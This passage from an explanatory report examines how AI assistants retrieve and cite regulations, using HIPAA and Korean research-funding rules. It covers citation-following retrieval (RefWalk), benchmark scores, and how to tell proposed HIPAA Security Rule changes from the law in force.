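The clearest contrast is between HIPAA and Korea's rules for publicly funded research. In *Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering*, Ju and Lee (2026) ran the same retrieval methods and models on 100 questions about HIPAA and 231 about the Korean rules.

The Korean collection contains 12 documents with 718 articles. The documents form five levels, from statutes through decrees, ministerial rules and official notices down to a manual for practitioners, and each level spells out what the one above leaves open. If a university asks whether it may charge an item to its grant, the answer may combine a duty in the statute, conditions in the decree and a spending limit in a notice. If the question involves a possible sanction, the answer also needs two articles on settling costs or disqualification,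 each from a different document.

Ju and Lee measured retrieval by the share of necessary provisions that appeared in the top ten results. They scored the citations in the final answers by precision and recall. Precision is the share of cited provisions that belong in the answer, and recall is the share of provisions belonging in the answer that were cited. F1 combines the two into one score out of 100. Claim F1 applies the same measure to the statements in an answer. The table's retrieval figures are for ordinary dense retrieval, which ranks passages by similarity of meaning, and its F1 scores are for plain RAG with the larger of two Qwen models.

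| Measure | HIPAA | Korean rules, all questions | Korean rules, one provision needed | Korean rules, hardest questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary provisions found | 90.0% | 55.9% | 86.5% | 35.0% |
| Citation F1 | 73.7 | 46.7 | 68.2 | 30.1 |
| Claim F1 | 61.8 | 37.7 | 44.7 | 32.7 |

The third and fourth columns help explain the gap between the first two. When a Korean question needed only one provision and had no conditions attached, retrieval and citation were nearly as good as on HIPAA. Both were much worse on the hardest questions, which combine a condition with another complication, such as a second document or a possible sanction. Dense retrieval found every necessary provision for only 3 of these 57 questions (5.3%), compared with 85.4% of the simplest questions.

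Using a stronger model helped only to a limited extent. On HIPAA, the smaller Qwen model had a citation F1 of 72.8, almost the same as the larger one. On the Korean rules, the larger model scored 46.7 and the smaller one 36.6, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, a leading commercial model at the time, scored only 46.2. The missing provisions probably explain this, since a model can't reliably cite an article that the retriever did not give it. Ju and Lee's own method, which follows the cross-references between documents, found 63.8% of the necessary Korean provisions and 99.0% of the HIPAA ones. Both figures are better than those for dense retrieval, but the gap between the Korean rules and HIPAA is slightly wider.

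Cross-references probably don't account for the whole difference. Claim F1 was 17 points lower on the simplest Korean questions than on HIPAA. BM25, the word-matching retriever, found 94.0% of the HIPAA provisions but only 34.8% of the Korean ones, the lowest of any method tested. Korean attaches particles and endings to words, which makes exact matches rarer and may partly explain the low score.

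The two sets of questions also have different origins. The Korean ones grew out of 56 real questions answered by a funding agency, which Ju and Lee used a language model to expand into realistic enquiries of varying difficulty. They built the HIPAA questions with an automated procedure that extracts individual rules from a regulation, so many of these probably turn on a single rule. A clinic with a stolen laptop has a harder problem, because it may need the definition of a breach, the duty to tell patients, the separate duty to tell HHS, and state law. These results are weak evidence that an assistant would find 90% of what such a clinic needs. They do show that a system can look nearly perfect on simple HIPAA questions and still fail badly on layered rules.

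An assistant can also score poorly on citations without fabricating anything, because it loses points for leaving out a provision or citing a real one that does not belong. Citation precision better reflects the errors that concern a compliance officer. It was 52.3% for the larger Qwen model on the Korean rules, so nearly half of the provisions it cited did not belong in the answer.

### Features that raise the likelihood of error

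Labels such as "health" and "tax" are therefore a rough guide to the risk at best. The features of a question and of the rules behind it explain more of the risk, and the evidence is strongest for depth of cross-reference. A reader can estimate this depth before asking an AI the question by opening the main provision and counting the other sections or documents it depends on.

Answering a tax question tends to require several legal documents. Ju and Lee had to include Korea's VAT Act and its rules in their collection on research funding because questions about eligible costs kept leading to them. A drug label is simpler because it sets out the approved uses and doses of one product in a single document. However, the labels of related drugs look alike, so a retriever could fetch the label of the wrong product and the model could then quote it accurately. This risk is a plausible inference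 from how retrieval works, not a measured rate.

Fields also differ in how fast their rules change. The standards in the HIPAA Security Rule have stayed much the same for years, whereas the IRS adjusts many tax thresholds for inflation every year. A model that answers from memory is likely to do worse on the thresholds, because its training text contains a different figure for each year. AA-Omniscience is a weak test of this problem. Its designers preferred recent sources, but fewer than 2% of the original questions concerned facts that first became public in 2025, so a model could do well on the benchmark and still miss most of last year's amendments.

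The risk also depends on how much public text exists about a rule. Models recall obscure facts worst, so an assistant answering from memory will probably do better on the HIPAA Privacy Rule than on a state's rules for a small category of clinic. Search should reduce this gap if the collection being searched contains the state rules.

The type of question affects the risk of error, but not in the same way for every system. Das and colleagues separated factual questions, which ask for one explicit point of law, from general research questions, which ask for an explanation of rules and conditions. On the civil code, E5 with GPT-5 had errors in 4.2% of its answers to factual questions and 25.6% of those to general ones. BM25 with Llama showed the opposite pattern, with errors in 75.0% of its answers to factual questions and 39.4% of those to general ones. The exact figures are uncertain because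 there were only 24 factual questions, but six of the eight systems did better on them, as we would expect if longer explanations leave more room for error.

How a user frames a question may also affect the risk of fabrication. In a June 2026 study, Varga found that models fabricated sources at a rate of 56.8% for questions about compliance and 37.6% for other questions. The result fits the idea that models invent references when users expect them. But the evidence is thin, because Varga is a consultant and the study's only author, the study concerned Hungarian companies, and the models had no search. An assistant that can look up the regulation might show a much smaller difference, or none.

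Early research on language models and law found that questions with false premises also raise the risk. Dahl, Magesh and colleagues examined an earlier generation of models in *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), and Das and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that models often fail to correct a user's wrong legal assumptions. People new to a field are presumably more likely to make such assumptions. A small business owner asking about an unfamiliar tax may therefore be at greater risk than a tax adviser asking about the same provision, even if the owner's question is simpler.

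### Likelihood of error and cost of error

These rates don't measure how much harm an error does. A field with a low error rate can still be dangerous if each error is expensive. Suppose an assistant is wrong in 2% of its answers in one field, where an error costs $50,000 on average, and in 20% of its answers in another, where an error costs $500. The expected cost per answer is $1,000 in the first field and $100 in the second. Actual costs are harder to calculate because many errors do no damage and some harms, such as a patient's injury from a wrong dose, are hard to express in money.

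Benchmark scores reflect a judgment about how bad a wrong answer is, often without drawing attention to it. The net score in AA-Omniscience deducts one point for a wrong answer, so answering is worthwhile whenever a model is more than 50% sure. That threshold is low for someone who has to rely on a filing deadline. Deducting nine points would raise the threshold to 90%. Claude Fable 5.2, which got 79% of the questions right and 12% wrong, would then score −29 instead of 67, and would have done better by declining every question. At the same penalty, a model with a hallucination rate of 4% scores above zero if it gets more than about 26% of the questions right. Fable might have declined more often if the prompt had stated the larger penalty, but the experiments with stated penalties give little reason to count on that.

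Some legal tests are stricter still. In Artificial Analysis' version of a benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey, an AI agent completes legal tasks using a set of source documents. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion. This standard is sensible for a document that a client will rely on, but probably too harsh for a first draft that a lawyer will check line by line.

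Ju and Lee also treat invented citations as the greater danger. They argue that a missing citation leaves an answer incomplete, while a false one creates a severe operational risk, so they accept lower recall in return for higher precision. This trade-off is reasonable when the reader is a specialist who will notice the gap, but much less convincing for a clinic manager with no other source of advice. If the assistant correctly tells her to notify patients of a breach but omits the duty to notify HHS, the clinic will break the law even if every citation in the answer is accurate.

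## Choosing sources by authority, legal status and date

Suppose a clinic manager asks an AI assistant whether HIPAA requires encryption and multi-factor authentication (logging in with a second proof of identity, such as a phone code, as well as a password). The official text with the answer is short and free to read. But HHS has also published a proposal that uses the same section number for different duties, and some commentators have described the proposal as law. The assistant's answer depends largely on which of these texts it reads.

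### The text in force

The current text of 45 CFR 164.312, in eCFR's *Technical safeguards*, covers encryption of stored ePHI in paragraph (a)(2)(iv) and of ePHI sent over a network in paragraph (e)(2)(ii). Both are labelled "Addressable", which means an organisation must encrypt if its own assessment finds encryption reasonable and appropriate. Section 164.306(d), in eCFR's *Security standards*, explains the label, so an assistant that retrieves only section 164.312 will miss the explanation.

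Section 164.312 does not mention multi-factor authentication. Paragraph (d) requires an organisation to verify that anyone seeking access to ePHI is who they claim to be, but does not specify how. Passwords may still be inadequate, because section 164.306 requires an organisation to weigh the risks to its data when it chooses security measures, and to keep reviewing its choices. A clinic that chose passwords in 2014 may have to change its method now that its staff log in from home.

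### The proposal and its numbering

In January 2025 HHS proposed to rewrite the section. Proposed paragraph (b) would require organisations to encrypt all ePHI, stored and in transit. Proposed paragraph (f) would require multi-factor authentication across the systems that hold ePHI or affect its security. Both duties would have exceptions for emergencies, for certain medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration has authorised, and for equipment that can't support the measure, provided the organisation has a written plan to move its data elsewhere. The encryption duty would also have an exception for patients who ask to receive their own records unencrypted.

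The rewrite would also renumber the section, so the same citation refers to different things in the two texts.

| Citation | Text in force | Text proposed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 164.312(a)(2)(iv) | Encryption of stored ePHI | Automatic logoff |
| 164.312(b) | Audit controls | Encryption |
| 164.312(c) | Integrity of ePHI | Configuration management |
| 164.312(d) | Authentication | Audit trail and system logs |
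| 164.312(e) | Transmission security | Integrity of ePHI |
| 164.312(f) | Does not exist | Authentication, including multi-factor |

An assistant that copies a citation of "proposed 164.312(b)" but drops the word "proposed" sends its user to the current 164.312(b), which is about recording activity in computer systems. The same problem arises in the section on administrative safeguards, where the duty to analyse risks is now at 164.308(a)(1)(ii)(A). The proposal would move it to 164.308(a)(2) and require an update at least once a year. The claim that HIPAA requires a yearly risk analysis is false today but would become true if HHS adopted that part of the proposal.

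The proposal is particularly easy to mistake for law once software has split it into passages. The first of its 125 pages identifies it as a notice of proposed rulemaking. The encryption duty comes 119 pages later, worded as a command to "encrypt all electronic protected health information at rest and in transit". Each printed page has "Proposed Rules" in its header, but a program that extracts the text may discard headers. Only a few passages contain wording that shows they are proposed, such as the transition provisions, which have bracketed placeholders where a law would have dates.

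The manager's wording makes the mistake more likely. The phrase "multi-factor authentication" occurs seven times in proposed paragraph (f) and never in the current section. A retriever that looks for passages resembling her question will therefore tend to rank the proposal above the law.

### Commentators who called the proposal law

HHS gives projected dates for its rules in the Unified Agenda, the US government's list of planned regulations. In the September 2025 edition, HHS projected final action on the Security Rule for May 2026. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) noted in July that this date had passed without action. *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (Higgins and Hafkey, 2026) reports that HHS then moved the date to July 2027 in the 2026 edition and reclassified the rule as a "long-term action".

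Some commentators had already announced the rule as final. The *2026 HIPAA Security Rule Update* by Medcurity, a compliance company, calls the revision "finalized text" and says that the Office for Civil Rights (OCR), the HHS office that enforces HIPAA, has begun citing it in settlements. The page, which survives in a May 2026 copy on another site, gives the final rule's publication date as 6 January 2025, the day HHS published the proposal. Later on the page, Medcurity says it expects the rule to become final in May 2026.

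If the retriever passes on only the paragraph about finalised text, the model's input won't include the contradiction that someone reading the whole page can see.

Many others made Medcurity's mistake. Physicians Practice's *Plot twist* (2026) describes the number of podcasts and webinars on the "new HIPAA Security Rule" as "mind numbing and inaccurate". An assistant therefore can't settle the question by counting how many pages agree, especially since websites copy one another. *Plot twist* makes a smaller error by stating as fact that HHS will not release the final rule until July 2027, which is only a projected date. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls all the agenda's timelines "aspirational" and suspects that HHS will adopt only some of the proposals.

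### A final rule that does not yet bind

The 15-day deadline for giving patients their records is part of a separate set of HIPAA changes, the Privacy Rule amendments. The official details are in *Department of Health and Human Services*, a letter of 3 December 2026 from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. HHS published the amendments as a final rule on 19 November 2026 (Federal Register, volume 91, page 74848), and they take effect on 19 January 2027.

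Gayed (2026) gives the compliance date as 19 July 2027 in *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records*. Gayed writes an investment newsletter, which is a weak source for a legal deadline, so an assistant should confirm the date in the Federal Register before a clinic relies on it. The date is plausible because it falls 181 days after the effective date, the same interval as in an earlier rule, HHS's *HIPAA Privacy Rule to Support Reproductive Health Care Privacy* (2024).

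In early December 2026, then, a clinic still has 30 days to answer a patient's request. An assistant would be wrong to report the 15-day deadline as current law or to call it a proposal. The Code should contain the new deadline from the effective date in January, but if Gayed's date is right and applies to this deadline, clinics will not have to meet it until July. During those six months, an assistant could read the eCFR correctly and still give a deadline that is not yet binding.

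A third HIPAA rule, which sets standards for electronic attachments to insurance claims, could add to the confusion. It took effect in May 2026, when HHS had been expected to finalise the Security Rule. A search for "HIPAA final rule May 2026" could therefore turn up a final rule that has nothing to do with requiring encryption.

The Regulation Identifier Number (RIN) is the surest way to tell these rules apart, because it stays with a rule from proposal to publication. The Security Rule revision has RIN 0945-AA22, and the Privacy Rule amendments have 0945-AA00. Davis Wright Tremaine gave the latter number in July, when the amendments were still a proposal, and GAO gave the same number in December, when they were final.

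### A bad answer and a good one

An assistant that had confused the two versions of section 164.312 might tell the manager:

> Yes. Under the 2026 HIPAA Security Rule, your clinic must encrypt all ePHI at rest and in transit (45 CFR 164.312(b)) and use multi-factor authentication (45 CFR 164.312(f)). The "addressable" category no longer exists.

In the current Code, one of the citations leads to audit controls and the other leads to nothing. Both match the proposal, so a reader who checks them there may conclude that the answer is sound. The answer isn't a fair account of the proposal either, because it leaves out the exceptions.

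A better answer would keep the two texts apart and date each one:

> HIPAA does not require encryption or multi-factor authentication in every case. In the official text as of 9 July 2026, encryption is "addressable" for stored ePHI (45 CFR 164.312(a)(2)(iv)) and for ePHI sent over a network (164.312(e)(2)(ii)). Your clinic must assess whether encryption is reasonable and appropriate and, if it is, encrypt. Otherwise, it must document why not and adopt an equivalent alternative where one is reasonable and appropriate (164.306(d)(3)). Section 164.312 does not mention multi-factor authentication, but it requires you to verify the identity of anyone seeking access to ePHI (164.312(d)), and your risk analysis may show that you need multi-factor authentication for this. In January 2025 HHS proposed to require both measures, with exceptions (90 FR 898). This was still a proposal on 4 November 2026.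 HHS projects final action for July 2027, but that date may change. State law or your contracts may also require more than HIPAA does. I recommend checking the current text of section 164.312 before you act.

The two status dates differ because the first is the date through which the eCFR text was current, and the second is the date on which the EHR Association still described the revision as a proposal. Writing "as of today" would imply a check that the assistant had not made. An assistant with access to the eCFR should open the section when the user asks and give the date it finds there. An assistant without access can at least give the older date, so the manager knows what period she has to check for later changes.

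The good answer is about four times as long as the bad one and contains more claims that could be wrong. Most of the extra length is necessary because any one-word answer to this question is misleading.

### Why authority alone is not enough

One safeguard is to rank sources by legal authority. For the manager's question, the Code comes first, HHS guidance second, and law firms and vendors last. When two sources conflict, the assistant follows the higher one.

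This ranking removes Medcurity's page but not the proposal. HHS wrote the proposal and published it in the government's official journal, so a system that ranks by publisher will place it above Higgins and Hafkey's client alert, which correctly describes the proposal as unfinished.

Old law causes a similar problem. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical safeguards* (2009) is an official edition of section 164.312, in which the section applies only to "a covered entity". The current text also covers business associates. FindLaw's *Technical safeguards* is an unofficial copy with a warning that it may be out of date, but its last update was in January 2025, and HHS has not amended the section since 2013. A billing company checking whether the section applies to it would do better with FindLaw's copy than with the official 2009 edition.

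According to a notice on its site, even the eCFR is not an official legal edition of the Code; the printed version is. Federal Register documents similarly come as a web page, which is easier to search, and a linked PDF, which is the official format. The eCFR is the best choice for everyday questions because it is continuously updated, but a lawyer preparing a filing should also check the official edition and any amendments since it was published.

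Legal status and date therefore have to be separate from authority in the assistant's records. For the questions about HIPAA, the records might look like this:

| Passage | Source | Legal status | Date of source | How to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 164.312(a)(2)(iv), encryption | eCFR | In force | 9 July 2026 | Answer from it |
| 164.306(d), meaning of "addressable" | eCFR | In force | 10 August 2026 | Answer from it |
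| Proposed 164.312(b), encryption | HHS | Proposed | 6 January 2025 | Mention only as a proposal |
| Privacy Rule amendments | GAO | Final, not yet binding | 3 December 2026 | Mention with their dates |
| 164.312, 2009 edition | Code of Federal Regulations | Superseded | 2009 | Use for past events only |
| "Finalized text" of the Security Rule | Medcurity | Commentary | May 2026 | Exclude |

The system should attach these details to every passage when it first stores the document, because a passage cut from the 2009 edition does not show the year. Official files make part of this easy. The file for the Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical safeguards* (2019) has a separate date field (1 October 2019), so software can copy the date without interpreting any prose. For a final rule, the record also needs separate fields for the effective date and the compliance date.

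Old versions are worth keeping if they are labeled correctly. If the billing company faces a dispute over something it did in 2009, the correct source is the 2009 edition, and using the current text would be misleading. The assistant therefore has to find out which date the question concerns before it chooses a version. Most users mean today and don't say so, but the assistant should ask for the date when a question involves a past breach or an old contract.

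Once the records exist, the system can filter passages by status and date, then rank the rest by authority. The filter removes proposals before the model sees them, so it works regardless of how the model behaves. When a user asks about upcoming changes, the system can let proposals through with a label. A developer could instead give the model every passage and instruct it to prefer current law, but that would leave the decision to the model. Experiments by Mohamadi and colleagues, in which models barely reacted to a stated penalty for errors, are a reason for caution about such instructions. The comparison is loose, though, because preferring one text to another is a different task from judging one's own confidence.

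### Checking for later changes

A record of legal status can go out of date the day after someone creates it, so the assistant or its maintainer has to look for later events. For a US regulation, the check has four steps:

1. Open the provision in the eCFR. Note the currency date at the top of the page and the amendment history in brackets below the text.
2. Search the Federal Register for documents since the last amendment that affect the same part of the Code. Note whether each is a proposed or a final rule.
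3. Use the RIN of each proposal to find out whether a final rule or a withdrawal followed.
4. For each final rule, look for its effective and compliance dates, and for any court ruling against it.

An assistant can easily read the wrong date in the first step. The eCFR page for section 164.312 listed title 45 as last amended on 2 July 2026, but that date applies to the whole title, which contains far more than HIPAA. The last entry in the section's own history is dated 25 January 2013. An assistant that mistook the title's date for the section's could tell a user that the encryption provision changed in July 2026, and Medcurity's page would appear to confirm it.

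The Federal Register provides a machine-readable record for each document, so software can carry out the second and third steps. In the record for the Security Rule revision, HHS (2025), the type is "Proposed Rule" and the effective date is empty. The record also lists the parts of the Code that the revision would change, the RIN, the public docket and the number of comments (4,747). A program that checked the type and the effective date would have rejected Medcurity's claim.

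However, the record describes only the document that HHS published in January 2025. It will still list that document as a "Proposed Rule" after HHS adopts or abandons the revision, so the search for later documents is still necessary. Parts of the record can also be out of date. Its page-view count dates from 25 July 2026, but its link to the Unified Agenda still led to the spring 2025 edition. By then, the 2026 edition had moved the projected date to July 2027.

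An official statement can have the same weakness. *HIPAA Security Rule NPRM*, HHS's page on the notice of proposed rulemaking, says that "the current Security Rule remains in effect" while HHS works on the revision, which directly answers Medcurity's claim. But HHS last reviewed the page on 27 December 2024, so the page alone is poor evidence of the law two years later.

Court rulings are the hardest changes to catch. The 2024 rule on reproductive health care took effect on 25 June 2024, with a compliance date of 23 December 2024. AHIMA's *OCR HIPAA Privacy Rule to Support Reproductive Health Care Privacy Final Rule* (2025) reports that a federal court in Texas vacated most of the rule on 18 June 2025. An assistant that recorded only the 2024 dates would have treated the whole rule as binding that summer. The court left in place changes to the privacy notices that organisations give patients,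 with a compliance date of 16 February 2026. The record therefore needs a status for each provision, because marking the whole rule "repealed" would also be wrong.

### What commentary is good for

AHIMA is a professional association for people who manage health records, and its fact sheet is commentary. The fact sheet is a quick way to learn about a ruling that could not appear in the text of the 2024 rule, and a user can then read the court's order. Commentary also helps users find the right provision, since a law firm's alert often gives the citation that a newcomer would not know to search for.

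An assistant that relies only on commentary repeats any errors in it. Hall Render's *HHS Finalizes HIPAA Standards for Health Care Claims Attachments and Electronic Signatures* (2026) gives 23 May 2026 as the effective date of the claims attachments rule, but an unofficial mirror of the Federal Register document gives 26 May. Three days will rarely matter for a rule with a two-year compliance period, but an assistant can't tell in advance which details in a summary are wrong.

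Commentators also disagree about a rule's status. The EHR Association says the Security Rule was removed from HHS's current agenda, while Higgins and Hafkey found it listed there as a long-term action. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the accounts differ because the rule is no longer in the main 2026 list but still appears in a search of the agenda's website. An assistant that read only the EHR Association's account might conclude that HHS had dropped the revision.

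Forecasts need the most care. In July 2026, Davis Wright Tremaine observed that HHS was planning a separate proposal on how quickly organisations must give patients their records. The firm said only that the plan "suggests" HHS would not finalise the 15-day deadline in the Privacy Rule amendments. This inference was sensible but wrong. If an assistant had told the manager that the 30-day deadline would stay, it would have presented an unsupported claim as fact, even though its source was a reputable law firm.

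### Closed collections and the open web

A developer can avoid pages like Medcurity's by restricting the assistant to a closed collection, a set of documents that someone has selected and keeps up to date. The alternative is to let the assistant search the open web and judge the sources itself. The closed collection has an advantage in the HIPAA case because an assistant that can read only the current Code cannot quote a false announcement of a final rule.

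Das and colleagues gave their systems fixed collections, as did Ju and Lee, while Artificial Analysis and Varga tested models without any search. None of these studies compares a curated collection with the open web, so they do not show how much curation reduces errors in general. Curation keeps bad documents away from the model, but Das and colleagues found that a model can still make errors when working from reliable ones.

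A closed collection can also lack a document that the answer needs, as Ju and Lee's did until they added Korea's VAT Act. If the clinic manager's assistant used a collection limited to HIPAA, it would miss any state law that requires encryption outright. It would then describe HIPAA accurately but mislead her about her duties. A good interface would tell her what the collection covers, so she knows the answer leaves out state law.

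Leaving out guidance can also make answers incomplete, even though guidance is not binding. As the EHR Association notes, HHS's guidance on breaches names technical publications that define when patient data counts as "unusable, unreadable, or indecipherable" to an outsider. HIPAA's duty to notify patients applies to breaches of unsecured data, so a clinic that encrypts its laptops to the named standards may not have to notify anyone if one is stolen. An assistant given only section 164.312 can tell the manager that encryption is addressable, but not that it could spare her from notifying every patient. It makes sense to include such guidance, labeled as distinct from the rules.

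The collection also needs upkeep. The two eCFR pages for the Security Rule show that title 45 changed on 2 July 2026 and again on 10 August. Most changes to the title have nothing to do with HIPAA, but someone has to check. A single final rule may also require separate updates to the collection on its publication, effective and compliance dates.

A maintainer who scans the Federal Register every two weeks should normally learn of a change well before it takes effect, because of the gap between a final rule's publication and its effective date. That gap was 61 days for the Privacy Rule amendments. A court can vacate a rule with immediate effect, so legal news needs to be checked more often.

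The two approaches work better together if the assistant draws every statement of law from the closed collection and uses the open web only to detect possible changes. Medcurity's page would then have prompted the system to look up RIN 0945-AA22, find no final rule, and leave the answer as it was. If the web search had instead found Pennic's article on the 15-day deadline, the same kind of lookup would have led to a final rule, which the maintainer could have added to the collection with its dates. Until then, the assistant could tell the user that a change has been reported and that it has not confirmed the report in an official source.

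## Retrieving every provision that governs the question

Suppose a clinic manager asks an AI assistant whose collection contains only current law, "Someone stole a laptop with patient records on it. Whom do we have to tell, and by when?" Five sections of HIPAA's Breach Notification Rule bear on the answer. Section 164.402 defines "breach" and "unsecured" health information. Section 164.404 requires notice to patients, section 164.406 requires notice to the media if the breach affects more than 500 residents of a state, and section 164.408 requires notice to HHS. Section 164.412 delays these notices if law enforcement says that giving them would impede a criminal investigation. If the assistant retrieves only section 164.404, it will leave out the rest without fabricating anything.

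### A retrieval pipeline, step by step

A typical system splits the regulations into passages, searches them by keyword and by meaning, reorders the results, and gives the best few to the model. A provision can drop out at any of these steps.

Many developers split text into passages of a fixed length. *From Naïve RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval* (de Costa, Anwar and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Ontario Power Generation, a Canadian electricity company, that started with passages of 500 to 800 tokens (words or word fragments). Splitting text this way can separate a duty from its exception. Splitting at the boundaries of provisions avoids this, and most provisions are short enough to keep whole. In the Korean research-funding rules that Ju and Lee used, the median article has 290 tokens. But the longest has 16,801, and a search that treats it as one unit may miss a relevant sentence in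 the middle. In *Legal-DC* (2026), a benchmark for legal question answering, combining fixed-size passages with whole articles worked better than either alone.

Even a cleanly extracted provision can be useless without related text, as with one that uses the word "addressable". STARA, a research system for statutes, therefore attaches definitions, cross-references and parent provisions to each passage (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmarking Legal RAG*).

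Keyword search usually means BM25, which counts the words a passage shares with the query and gives rare ones more weight. It works well when the user types a section number or a legal term, but badly for the manager, because section 164.404 contains "breach" and "individual" but not "laptop", "stolen" or "patient". STARA had a similar problem with the keyword filters it uses to narrow a search. In a test on state law, it missed 69 answers, 24 of them on two questions about points that states word in many different ways.

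Dense retrieval, or search by meaning, converts the question and each passage into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and retrieves passages whose numbers are close to the question's. It can connect a stolen laptop with a breach. But an exception often doesn't resemble the question it affects. For example, Section 164.412 is about criminal investigations, which the manager didn't mention. *LegalMALR* (2026) notes that both kinds of search perform poorly when a question lacks legal terms or involves several provisions.

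Many systems combine the two scores:

score = α × meaning score + (1 − α) × keyword score,

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. De Costa's team also excludes passages from the wrong filing or year before ranking the rest. Another remedy is to change what the system searches for. Kim and Min's QA-RAG (2024), a chatbot for pharmaceutical guidelines, searches with a model's draft answer as well as the user's question. A draft is more likely to contain the guideline's vocabulary, though it could also contain an invented duty that sends the search astray.

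Next, a reranker processes the question together with each candidate passage and evaluates whether the passage helps answer it. This is more accurate than comparing embeddings but slower, so the reranker processes only the first few dozen results. It can't recover a provision that the first search missed. It also evaluates passages one at a time, so it may reject a decree that matters only in combination with a statute.

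Recall is the average share of necessary provisions that appear in the top ten results. Full coverage is the share of questions for which the top ten contain every necessary provision. On the Korean rules, adding a reranker to dense retrieval raised recall from 55.9% to 57.9%, but full coverage only from 38.5% to 39.0%.

Finally, the system passes the top results to the model. Passing more of them makes it likelier that the governing provisions are included, but it also gives the model more irrelevant text to misuse. Ju and Lee gave a model only the correct provisions and then padded the set to ten with closely linked ones that did not belong in the answer. Citation precision for plain RAG fell from 100% to 82.3%. (The 100% means little, since the model had nothing wrong to cite.)

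Early tests were not designed to catch missing exceptions. To build ObliQA, Gokhan, Wang and colleagues (*RegNLP in Action*, 2024) had GPT-4 write questions about 40 financial regulation documents from Abu Dhabi, and kept 27,869 of the questions. About 76% of these have a single source passage. For the others, the researchers grouped rules by topic and picked from each group at random, without following legal references. A system could therefore do well on ObliQA without tracing an exception. Their score for written answers did reward completeness, since it included the share of the source's obligations that the answer covered.

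### How RefWalk follows citations

Ju and Lee designed their retrieval method, RefWalk, for questions whose answers are spread over several documents. It relies on a map of the regulations in which each provision is a point and each cross-reference is a link. The links have six types:

- A provision is part of a larger one.
- It refers to another provision.
- It delegates detail to a lower-level rule.
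- It specifies the detail that a higher-level rule left open.
- It defines a term.
- It requires a form.

For example, the phrase "as prescribed by the Presidential Decree" creates a delegation link from a statute to the decree. Fixed rules extract the links from such stock phrases, so no language model can invent one, and rebuilding the map after an amendment takes little compute.

A language model reduces each question to a "topic anchor", which consists of the core topic and four conditions: the actor, the time, the amount, and the situation. In one of Ju and Lee's examples, the question is whether a graphics processor costing 30 million won or more needs prior approval. The topic is prior approval for buying equipment, the time is before the purchase, and the amount is at least 30 million won.

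RefWalk then builds three versions, or views, of the question. The narrow view is the user's own wording. The wide view contains only the topic and conditions, so it can match a general rule that has nothing to do with graphics processors in particular. The middle view combines the two. The search proceeds as follows:

1. Dense retrieval with the middle view fetches 50 candidates.
2. From up to ten of these, RefWalk moves one step along links that refer, delegate or specify, and adds the provisions it reaches. It multiplies their scores by 0.7 because they are indirect evidence. If several routes lead to a provision, it keeps the highest score.
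3. A reranker ranks the enlarged pool three times, once for each view.
4. A fusion rule merges the three rankings, and the top ten go to the model.

The second step would help a great deal with the stolen laptop, because section 164.404 mentions sections 164.406, 164.408 and 164.412. A search that finds the duty to tell patients can therefore reach the other two duties and the police exception in one step. It may still miss the definition of a breach. RefWalk's map records which provision defines a term, but the expansion does not follow those links, so the ordinary search has to find the definition.

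The fusion rule gives each provision d the score

score(d) = max over views of 1/(k + rank),

where rank is the provision's position in a view's list and k is a constant, which Ju and Lee set at 60. Suppose one provision ranks 1st in the wide view and 40th in the other two. Its best reciprocal is 1/61, or 0.0164. Another provision ranks 10th in all three views and scores 1/70, or 0.0143. The first one wins.

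The more common method adds the reciprocals, which reverses the order. The first provision gets 1/61 + 1/100 + 1/100 = 0.0364, and the second gets 3/70 = 0.0429. Adding favours provisions that rank well in several views, while taking the maximum helps retain a provision that ranks high in only one, such as a delegated rule worded very differently from the question. However, with the maximum, an irrelevant provision that ranks first in one view also scores 0.0164.

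The value of k affects the order of provisions only because RefWalk later multiplies the scores of practitioner manuals by 0.7 to favour binding law. Without that adjustment, the order would be the same for any k, since a provision's highest reciprocal always comes from its best rank. With k at 60, a manual section that ranks first falls behind an article whose best rank is 27th, which in practice keeps it out of the top ten. With k at 10, it falls only to about sixth place. This probably explains why Ju and Lee got identical recall for every k they tried from 30 to 200 and slightly different recall at 10.

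### How often the search finds everything

The table shows the results on all 231 Korean questions.

| Method | Recall | Full coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Dense retrieval | 55.9% | 38.5% |
| Dense retrieval with reranking | 57.9% | 39.0% |
| The same, with citation links | 60.6% | 43.3% |
| RefWalk | 63.8% | 45.9% |

RefWalk retrieved everything necessary for 106 questions, compared with 90 for dense retrieval with reranking. Most of that gain came from following citations, which any developer could add to an existing system. The evidence for the fusion rule is weaker, because adding the reciprocals instead of taking the maximum lowered recall by only 0.9 points, to 62.9%. The maximum did better on just one group, 45 questions that mostly involve several documents or many provisions, where recall was 44.0% against 36.2%. It did slightly worse on the easier questions and on the very hardest.

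RefWalk's full coverage was 89.6% on questions that need one provision and have no conditions attached. It fell to 59.3% and 20.0% at the next two levels of difficulty, and to 10.5% (6 of 57) on the hardest questions, which need about six provisions on average. Even a search with a 90% chance of finding each of six provisions, independently of the others, would find all six only 53% of the time. To find all six 90% of the time, it would need a 98% chance of finding each one.

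Full coverage is a strict measure, and the answer key makes it somewhat stricter than it should be. Four practitioners reviewed 60 of the questions. For a fifth of those questions, at least two reviewers thought the key listed unnecessary provisions, so some "incomplete" results may have been good enough. No two reviewers agreed that a provision was missing from the key for any question.

Still, for more than half of the Korean questions, the best method tested missed at least one provision on the list. The model may write a fluent answer anyway, and the reader can't tell from it that a condition or a sanction is missing. Checking each sentence against the retrieved passages won't reveal the gap, because every sentence may be correct. An assistant therefore shouldn't present a list of duties as complete just because it can cite a source for each one.

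Software can catch some of the gaps by finding every provision that the retrieved text mentions but that has not itself been retrieved. It can then either fetch those provisions or name them in the answer. If it names them, the clinic manager would at least read that section 164.404 refers to an exception in section 164.412 that the assistant has not examined. Ju and Lee did not test such a warning, and it would miss any relevant provision that the retrieved passages do not mention.

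RefWalk takes only about two seconds longer than plain RAG to answer a question, averaging 9.4 seconds instead of 7.5. Its map may be harder to transfer because it depends on the formulaic way Korean regulations cite one another. Ju and Lee expect difficulty with other languages and with law made mainly by courts. US federal regulations also cite by section number, so the method would probably suit them better than case law.

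### What commercial tools achieve

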